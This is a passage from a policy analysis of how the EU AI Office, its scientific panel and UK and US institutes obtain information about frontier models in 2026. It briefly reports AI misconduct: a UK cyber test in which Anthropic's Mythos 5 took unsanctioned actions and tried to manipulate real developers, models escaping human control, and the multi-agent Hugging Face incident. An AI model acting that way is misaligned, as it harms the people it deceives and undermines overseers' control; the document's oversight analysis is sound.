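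The EU's legal powers also cannot always overcome another government's restrictions. AFP reported, in a story carried by The New Indian Express, that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders. An unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission could not yet compel access when Mythos first appeared, but a fine would be a poor way to get access from a company that had to choose between obeying Brussels and obeying Washington.

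### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Two news reports from 26 August support this date. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies had been sent requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

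The 29 August date, which Mondaq gives and the opening section repeats, is therefore too late. It may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

Some requests, on safety and security, went to developers of the most advanced models. The Office asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other requests, on copyright and training data, went to the unresponsive companies described in the previous section.

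Counts of that group range from about 20 to more than 30. According to Boursorama, the Commission said "more than thirty" companies had received requests on either subject, which probably explains the difference.

None of the reported questions was about whether a model belonged in the systemic-risk class. But Mätzler notes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office must therefore have had a working list of companies whose models it considered to be in the class, presumably drawn up from notifications and informal talks. It has not published such a list.

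#### What a "simple" request obliges a company to do

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must not mislead. The Digital Omnibus applies the same rule to AI systems. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* shows that member states added this exemption while negotiating the amendments.

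Article 91 makes no such exception for models. The provider must supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it fails to comply, whatever the letter is called. In practice, the Commission seems likely to give companies a second chance. Euractiv describes a procedure in which the Commission sends another request if the first goes unanswered, and fines the company only if it ignores that one too. This caution is sensible because a company fined for ignoring a "simple" request could argue that the Commission had led it to think a reply was optional.

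Each request, even if unanswered, restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine for a breach. In most cases, the total period cannot exceed ten years.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission did not name the companies it wrote to in August. Virkkunen said some providers had received no request because the Office was already in close dialogue with them. In early September, a spokesman described contact with OpenAI and Anthropic in similar terms.

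OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, as Constantin reports from Euronews. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named both companies as recipients of formal requests on 9 October. According to KultureGeek, the Commission sent each company two requests, asking how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

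The replies arrived on 24 November, and their contents are not public. Because the Commission gathered this information under Article 91, it can now evaluate the models to check compliance if it finds the replies insufficient. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings, which could lead to fines, in December or January, but the Commission does not have to open them before testing a model. It has not announced an evaluation of either company's models.

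### Staff and speed

Estimates of the AI Office's size vary. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the spring of 2026. The Office had 145 staff in July, but AFP reported around 125 in October. The reports don't explain the drop, which may only reflect different ways of counting. Plans to add 38 people would help, though Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

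About 40 safety specialists can probably read the replies from a few frontier developers. Testing models takes much more work, because each evaluation needs people who can run a frontier model on unfamiliar infrastructure and draw out abilities that its developer may have missed. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, partly to support this work, and it can hire outside experts. It also has to keep up with developments in frontier AI. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Office presented a review of recent capabilities, incidents and automated AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders.

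More staff would not remove the delays built into the procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic replied about six and a half weeks after AWP reported the requests. OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after first warning about the model's cyber capabilities. If the Office had sent a request on the day of that warning and waited as long for an answer, the answer would have come more than two weeks after the release.

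Formal cases take even longer. The Commission opened proceedings against X, the social network, within months of the Digital Services Act's strictest rules taking effect in August 2023, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year. The EU official who spoke to AFP admitted that the Commission might also hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends so much on their technology.

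## How does a scientific panel get information from developers?

The AI Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, whose tasks include advising on which models belong in the systemic-risk class. The panel can warn the AI Office about a model and ask the Commission to request documents, and its members can test models on the Commission's behalf. The panel itself has no power over developers, so the Commission or its AI Office decides in each case whether a developer has to hand anything over.

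### The panel and its members

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the scientific panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The panel helps develop tests of what models can do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission took applications until September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*.

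Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its own enforcement powers began. The panel did not exist for the first ten months of that year.

At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those countries gets between one and three seats if it has suitable applicants. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on frontier AI. Zenner wanted people who had tested models while working outside the leading companies. According to the European Commission's list of members, Malta and Cyprus each got a seat, but so did several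 people with that experience, including Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR.

Members serve in a personal capacity for two years. During that time, they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They publish their interests and must not disclose what they learn in confidence through the panel. The Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

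### Asking the Commission to request documents

For each task, the Commission can appoint one panel member as rapporteur to lead the work and two others as contributors. A rapporteur who needs information from a developer can apply to the AI Office if at least a third of the panel (20 of 60 members) agrees. The application must show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the information and is requesting no more detail than the task requires.

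The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking the developer's trade secrets into account. It has two weeks from receiving a complete application. If it asks for more information, the application does not count as complete until that information arrives. It may refuse if it gives the panel its reasons, and it reports its decisions to the AI Board. If it agrees, the Commission can send the developer a request under Article 91(3), which the developer must answer like any other.

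On the panel, only the rapporteur and the two contributors can read the developer's answer, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use it solely for the stated purpose and explain how they will keep it confidential. The Office can still withhold the answer at this stage if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk. Because of the promise, a rapporteur who finds signs of an unreported model in one inquiry cannot freely use them in another.

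For classification, a request on the panel's behalf has an advantage over the Commission's own. An ordinary request must help the Commission check compliance, which makes it doubtful whether the Commission can ask for test results on a model below the compute threshold. Under the European Commission's text of Article 91(3), a request for the panel must instead be necessary for the panel's tasks, and advising on classification is one of them. If the AI Office asked the panel whether a distilled model belonged in the class, it would have a much better legal basis for obtaining the results. (Article 91(3) actually cites the paragraph of Article 68 on who may be a member, but the 2025 regulation treats this as a reference to the paragraph on tasks.)

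The procedure works less well when the panel acts on its own initiative. Members may start preparing an alert at any time, but only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can apply for a developer's documents. If the Commission appoints nobody, the members have to write their alert without the documents.

### Sending a qualified alert

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level (point a) or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class (point b). The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the provider. A simple majority of all members must support it, which is 31 if every seat is filled. The panel's rules of procedure may allow voting by silence, which counts members who do not object as agreeing, so an alert can pass even if busy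 members don't reply.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. If it decides not to use them, it closes the alert. Recital 163 describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 states only that the European Commission "may" act. The 2025 regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses to request documents, but not when it closes an alert.

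The voting and confidentiality rules work poorly together. If the case for an alert depends on a developer's documents, only three members can read them but 31 must vote, so at least 28 voters will not have seen the evidence. They would have to trust the rapporteur's account, and a detailed account might itself breach confidentiality.

### Which alerts can lead to a designation?

Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model under the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after an alert about concrete risk under point (a). It does not mention point (b) alerts, although those are the ones about classification. Article 51, in the European Commission's text, refers to designation after a qualified alert without distinguishing between the two grounds.

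The omission may be a drafting mistake. The Future of Life Institute's explainer treats an alert on either ground as a possible route to designation. Recital 113 of the AI Act states that the scientific panel should alert the AI Office to models that should possibly be classified as having systemic risk.

But the text can also make sense as written. Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate a model with systemic risks that its provider never reported, and Recital 113 describes that power just before discussing alerts. Lawmakers may have meant point (b) alerts to lead to designation under Article 52(1), and point (a) alerts to designation under Article 52(4).

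On either reading the Commission can still designate the model, because it can always act on its own initiative and treat the alert as information. The choice of paragraph affects when the developer's duties begin. If the developer should have reported the model, they apply from the day it met the condition, but if the Commission relies on Annex XIII alone, they apply only from the day the developer learns of the decision. For a model that reached the threshold on 1 March and was designated on 1 September, the duties to test the model, reduce its risks and secure it would start six months later in the second case.

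The wording could also lead panel members to describe a suspected frontier model as a concrete risk to the EU, if they believe that only a risk alert can lead to designation. That risk is hard to substantiate when nobody outside the company can use the model. For an unreleased model, the panel would do better to send a point (b) alert and leave the Commission to designate on its own initiative. No court has ruled on these questions. Christoph Winter, quoted in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), says that many of the most important provisions on these models have more than one reasonable interpretation.

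### Testing a model for the Commission

If the Commission appoints panel members to evaluate a model, they may get access to its source code and weights. But the Commission only appoints evaluators once it has decided to investigate, so this access cannot help the panel form its first suspicion.

The panel does not automatically receive the evaluator's results, because the evaluator works for the Commission and is bound by confidentiality. If the evaluator is a panel member and the Commission concludes that the appointment could compromise their independence in a current panel task, it must give that task to someone else. This could exclude the only panel member who had examined the model from the task.

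The Commission can also hire outside evaluators. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight.

### What the panel has done since June 2026

So far, the panel has mainly contributed to the investigation of the summer's incidents. On 9 October it held a special meeting with the Commission's Henna Virkkunen, where members discussed models that had escaped human control, how well people can still monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The panel has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

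The Commission describes these as the AI Office's own requests, so the panel seems to have influenced them without using the formal procedure in Article 91(3). This suits the panel and the AI Office while they agree on what to ask, but it gives the panel no right to have a question included. In its account, the Commission does not say whether any panel members will see the replies.

By early November the members had nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. The panel first met in person on 23 November and discussed the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Classification was not among these topics, though the work on evaluations could well inform it. There is no public record of the panel sending a qualified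 alert.

### An unreleased model that the panel suspects

Suppose a developer has finished a new model, uses it only in-house, and has not reported it to the Commission. Some panel members suspect that the model meets the criteria for the systemic-risk class.

A developer's public statements might be enough to justify the suspicion, although a company that wanted to hide a model would not make them. For example, OpenAI's August warning about Astra's cyber capabilities could reasonably have led a panel member to suspect before the release that the model had frontier capabilities.

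Outside estimates of compute are much less reliable. Suppose members know from construction records and company announcements that the developer has a data centre with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. On the Commission's assumptions about their speed, all of them together would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 12 days. But the members don't know how many of the chips the developer used for this model, or for how long. If it used between a tenth of them for 10 days and all of them for 60 days, the total would be between 8.5 × 10^23 and 5.1 × 10^25 operations. Members can tell from this estimate that the developer could have crossed the threshold, but not whether it did.

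Tests of a developer's earlier models help the panel assess an unreleased model if the earlier ones were close to the frontier, because a company rarely trains a new flagship to be worse than its last one. They are little help with a new developer, which has few or no earlier models to test.

Some members may know more through their other work. For example, Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that Wijk co-wrote an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. But outside evaluators usually sign confidentiality agreements, so a member who has tested an unreleased model under one could not simply share the results with the panel.

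A leaked table of test results would be stronger evidence, but using it would be legally risky. EU trade secrets law restricts the use of information by anyone who knows, or should know, that the source had no right to disclose it. The law makes an exception for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. A panel member relying on this exception would want to be fairly sure that the developer had a duty to report the model, and that duty is disputed for models used only in-house.

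An employee of the developer could also give the panel information. EU whistleblower law mainly protects people who report within their company or to a designated authority, not to an individual panel member, so the employee would be safer using the AI Office's reporting tool. The Office would then have the best evidence, but the 2025 regulation doesn't require it to tell the panel.

Three panel members can also ask the chair to arrange a hearing with companies and other outsiders. Nobody has to attend, and the Secretariat must publish the conclusions, so a developer is unlikely to describe a secret model there.

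The Act does not define "reason to suspect". The standard must be lower than proof, because an alert imposes no duties on the developer and only allows the Commission to start investigating. The compute estimate probably would not meet the standard on its own, but probably would if combined with strong results from earlier models and a public remark about the new model's abilities.

The panel would also need reason to think that the model was general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) shows how hard this can be, even with a model that outsiders have studied. ESM3 generates proteins, and the paper argues that it could make biological weapons easier to develop. But the paper concludes that the Commission does not seem able to classify ESM3 as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, because the Act is ambiguous and the Commission's guidelines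 interpret it narrowly.

The members could try to obtain the developer's documents before they sent an alert. The process could then stop at any of these points:

| Step | Who decides | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing a rapporteur | The Commission | It appoints nobody |
| Applying for documents | 20 of 60 members | Too few agree |
| Requesting the documents | AI Office and Commission | The Office finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate |
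| Answering | The developer | It argues that the Act doesn't cover the model |
| Reading the answer | AI Office | It sees a security risk |
| Sending an alert | 31 of 60 members | Too few agree |
| Acting on the alert | AI Office | It closes the alert |
| Designating the model | The Commission | It finds the evidence too weak |

Even if nothing stopped it, this process would be slow. The AI Office has two weeks to process the application and another two to process the alert. If the developer took six and a half weeks to answer, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the autumn, the Office would decide on the alert about ten and a half weeks after the application, not counting the time the panel needed to meet and vote. The panel could save about two months by sending the alert without applying first, but it would have less evidence, and the Office could close the alert more easily.

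### Panels that get a full dossier, and panels that get none

Expert panels in medicine and food safety get information from companies because the companies need approval to sell their products. A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU must send the European Medicines Agency the results of its laboratory tests and clinical trials, including the unfavourable ones. The agency's committee of experts has up to 210 days to assess them, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. The European Food Safety Authority works in a similar way when a company seeks approval for products such as pesticides or genetically modified foods. Since 2021, companies have also had to tell the authority about the studies they commission to support an application, which makes it harder to leave out a study with unfavourable results.

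These experts are also advisers, and the Commission, often with the member states, decides whether to approve the product. The company gives the experts information because it cannot sell without approval and loses money until it answers their questions. The AI Act requires no approval for general-purpose models, so giving its panel the same formal status as the medicines committee would not produce the same flow of documents.

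Some scientific bodies, at the other extreme, depend on published research and voluntary help. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) has an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, who provided only technical feedback. Relying on published research and voluntary help works for a survey of the science, because a survey can leave out a model that nobody has written about.

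The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no access rights either. A draft of its mandate, quoted in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), called for "evidence-based scientific assessments" of AI's capabilities and risks. In September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports the panel's finding that around 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The METR and Redwood Research investigation that Wijk co-wrote had published closely matching figures a month earlier. The UN panel could analyse the incident in detail because the facts were already public. When António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the brief, he could do little more than encourage experts from leading AI companies to engage with the panel.

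The EU panel falls between these two groups. Unlike the UN panel, it can obtain confidential documents, but only if the Commission agrees to request them. Developers do not need the EU panel's approval.

### Should the panel have powers of its own?

The best reason to let the panel demand information itself is that the Commission has interests the panel does not share. The Commission negotiates with the US government, and an EU official has admitted that it might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies. It could refuse a scientifically sound request from the panel for political reasons, and outsiders might never know. A panel with its own powers could also act before the Commission had decided whether a case was worth pursuing.

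Others have proposed strengthening the panel or widening access to evidence without going that far. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarises an analysis by Farrell, a commentator who recommends a stronger panel and more outside evaluation, so that the EU can combine its legal powers with the technical skill of Britain's AI Security Institute. Perez argues that supervising authorities and independent evaluators should have enforceable access to evidence, so that someone can stop a dangerous system in time. Panel members could benefit from that access when they serve as evaluators, but the panel as a whole is neither an authority nor an evaluator.

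The case against giving the panel its own power to demand documents is partly practical. Its members are mostly academics and researchers with other jobs, and using that power requires lawyers, secure storage and staff to chase late replies. The AI Office has these, but in limited supply. Developers would also have good reason to worry about 60 people in dozens of institutions requesting their secrets, especially when some work for organisations that also test their competitors' models.

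There is also a legal obstacle to letting the panel issue binding demands. Since its 1958 judgment in *Meroni*, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how far EU institutions can delegate discretionary powers to other bodies, though it later relaxed this somewhat for EU agencies with clearly defined powers. The panel is an advisory group, and lawmakers would probably have to turn it into something closer to an agency before it could issue such demands and defend them in court.

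On balance, the panel should stay advisory but be harder for the Commission to ignore. If the AI Office had to forward the panel's properly supported requests unless it could show a specific security problem, the panel would get most of the benefit of having its own powers, and the Commission would remain answerable in court. Lawmakers would have to amend the Act to impose that duty, because Article 91(3) leaves the decision to the Commission. With the member states' approval, the Commission could make two smaller changes by revising its 2025 regulation. It could let the panel choose a rapporteur for alerts that the panel prepares on its own initiative, and it could require the AI Office to explain why it closes an alert.

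## What access do governments get when they have to ask?

Britain and the United States were testing unreleased AI models, with the developers' agreement, well before the EU could demand access to one. The two governments have so far seen more of unreleased models this way than the Commission has under the AI Act. But a developer can refuse, and in 2026 the EU found that a developer's own government can hinder access even when the developer agrees.

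### The promises of 2023 and the complaints of 2024

The practice dates from Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A group of governments, including the EU, and leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed a plan for governments to help test the next generation of models before and after release. The plan was not legally binding and did not specify what companies had to hand over or when. Britain's new institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), began evaluating advanced models that month, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

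Within months, the two sides disagreed about what the companies had promised. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that developers were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-release testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. Meta's Nick Clegg objected to companies having to repeat the process in each country.

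Access improved once the United States had an institute too. The American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 but left its main work largely unchanged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, after renegotiating its two agreements from 2024. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Tom's Hardware concludes that every major American developer now takes part, but Meta was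 not among the five companies with agreements.

### What the two institutes see

Both institutes test models in a less restricted form than customers get. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in its announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The UK's AISI explained after an incident in July 2026 that it tests models with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. This is the right kind of access for classification because safeguards can hide what a model can do.

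Anthropic has gone further. In September 2025 it said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, in non-public configurations and with internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Researchers who test both an early and a late version can measure how much post-training has added.

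NIST's announcement doesn't mention weights or training records. CAISI might therefore know how well a model breaks into computer networks without knowing whether its training used more than 10^25 operations. CAISI's tests also concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The AI Act's systemic-risk class depends on a model's capabilities more generally, so good evidence about cyberattacks would only partly show whether a model belongs in that class.

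Neither institute seems to have published a standard length for its tests. In the weeks before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent "thousands of hours in total" attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If the total was 3,000 hours over four weeks, that is equivalent to about 19 people working full time across all those organisations.

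Testing at this depth can be dangerous. In late July the UK institute ran one cyber exercise 122 times across seven models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to manipulate real software developers. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. A developer could cite this as a reason to be careful about who gets an unfiltered model, although OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own tests that summer.

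The UK institute publishes some of its results. It released its evaluation of Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. In June, however, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its findings inside the government. The pause deprives foreign regulators of one of the few sources of evidence about a model other than its developer.

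Neither institute can force a developer to take part. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, though some members of Congress have drafted bills to give it one.

### The White House plan to vet models

On 4 May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order to vet new models before release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that under the option being discussed, the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence would oversee the reviews. A bad review would not necessarily block a release. Hatheway objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that the companies under review would help design the system.

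President Trump postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed the order on 2 June. By then the White House had cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

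The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in effect sets up a procedure for classifying models before release. Officials must develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA determines whether a model qualifies. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

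This comes closer to measuring capability than the AI Act's compute threshold does, and it can happen earlier than most of the tests that would inform a European designation. But the order imposes no duties on the developer of a covered model, and a developer that never asks breaks no rule.

The order sets the 30-day period before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. News reports usually describe it as a period before public release, which could be months later. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered three would still be within the order's terms.

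The order shifted the lead on this work from CAISI to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, which are in charge of the benchmarks and the framework. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is only consulted, and the order does not name it among the offices that advise the NSA director on which models are covered. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

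#### An unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what was in it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). They could not photograph the document, so some have since been working from memory.

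Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, they describe a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. It excludes models whose weights anyone can download, whereas the Commission wants especially early notice of those. During a review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it.

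Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. This is a sensible way to test what customers will get, but a poor way to learn about a model that a company has already been using internally for months. It also seems inconsistent with the order, which invites developers to ask about models still under development.

Five weeks later, the companies were still unsure how to start a review, who would conduct it and which models it covered, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One source summed up the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The few companies involved may know, but a smaller developer, or a foreign regulator hoping to rely on the American result, would get no guidance from such a definition. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)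 reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It calls for better internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced any way to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

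#### Can Washington stop a release?

The order does not let the government stop a model's release. Under Section 3(c), it cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. An official who disliked the test results could try to persuade the developer to hold the model back, or could look for authority in another law.

Within ten days, on 12 June, the government used a compulsory power, export controls, to suspend foreign access to two Anthropic models, one of which was already on sale to the public. It also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). An export order issued just before a launch would presumably work at least as well, because few developers could sell a model worldwide without serving foreigners. The United States therefore has a voluntary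 system for examining models and a separate, compulsory power that can take them off the market, which developers will keep in mind when deciding whether to cooperate with the voluntary system.

Cooperation did not protect Anthropic, though. Government testers had spent weeks on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the order came anyway.

### The Mythos case, April to September 2026

Because of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, Anthropic gave it only to 12 US technology companies and about 40 other organisations. The UK institute, AISI, also tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to. Kanishka Narayan, a British minister, said on 10 April that the government was already acting on the findings.

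Most European authorities had little or no access to Mythos. According to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a Politico report, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was the only one in Europe to say it was discussing the model with Anthropic. Contact had begun some weeks before the announcement, and the BSI thought the conversations gave it significant insight into how Mythos worked, but it had not tested the model. The Dutch agency said that without technical details it could hardly verify the impact of the flaws Mythos had found. The AI Office was in talks with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but the Commission would not say whether those talks covered Mythos or whether the Office had access to it.

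In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without waiting for a request. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer and named ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as possible recipients. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, he contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, saying the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic but had not reached the point of discussing access. He avoided the question of whether the Commission had requested Anthropic's Mythos. The UK institute was already testing a newer version of Mythos, which became the first model to complete all of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, according to The Decoder.

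Anthropic made its own offer to ENISA in the last week of May, when EU officials met its executives in San Francisco. The Commission confirmed this on 1 June. Regnier said the Commission wanted access so it could see the potential risks clearly, and warned that more models of this kind were coming. The two sides still had to settle the terms. One sensitive point was what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* describes this as access through Mythos itself, which is a reasonable concern if an agency plans to use a powerful hacking tool on its own networks.

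#### The American export order

In early June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public. On 12 June it received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To comply, it switched both models off for everyone.

The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* traces that concern to security researchers at Amazon. According to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti,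 2026), officials acted because they suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos. Both reasons may be true, but the second would better explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was never on public sale.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute, with clear and fair rules based on technical facts.

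On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June he wrote that the company no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 for domestic and international partners.

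#### What ENISA received

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Selected partners had received the model about three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reports that ENISA could examine the model's cyber capabilities and security defences. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

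The model was already out of date. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and the Commission's spokesman said ENISA would not get the new version, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

The UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release either. The Financial Times first reported this, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it as the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Comparable American organisations had access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic gave no public reason and that British officials feared American companies were turning protectionist in line with the Trump administration.

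The exclusion seems to have been temporary. The UK institute's December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, includes tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

| Model | Release to partners | UK institute | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Had tested it by 10 April | No confirmed testing |
| Mythos 5 | June | Was testing it by late July | ENISA was testing it by 10 September |
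| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Reportedly no access before release | No access as of 10 September |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Tested a pre-release version | No public information |

### Why the EU had to wait

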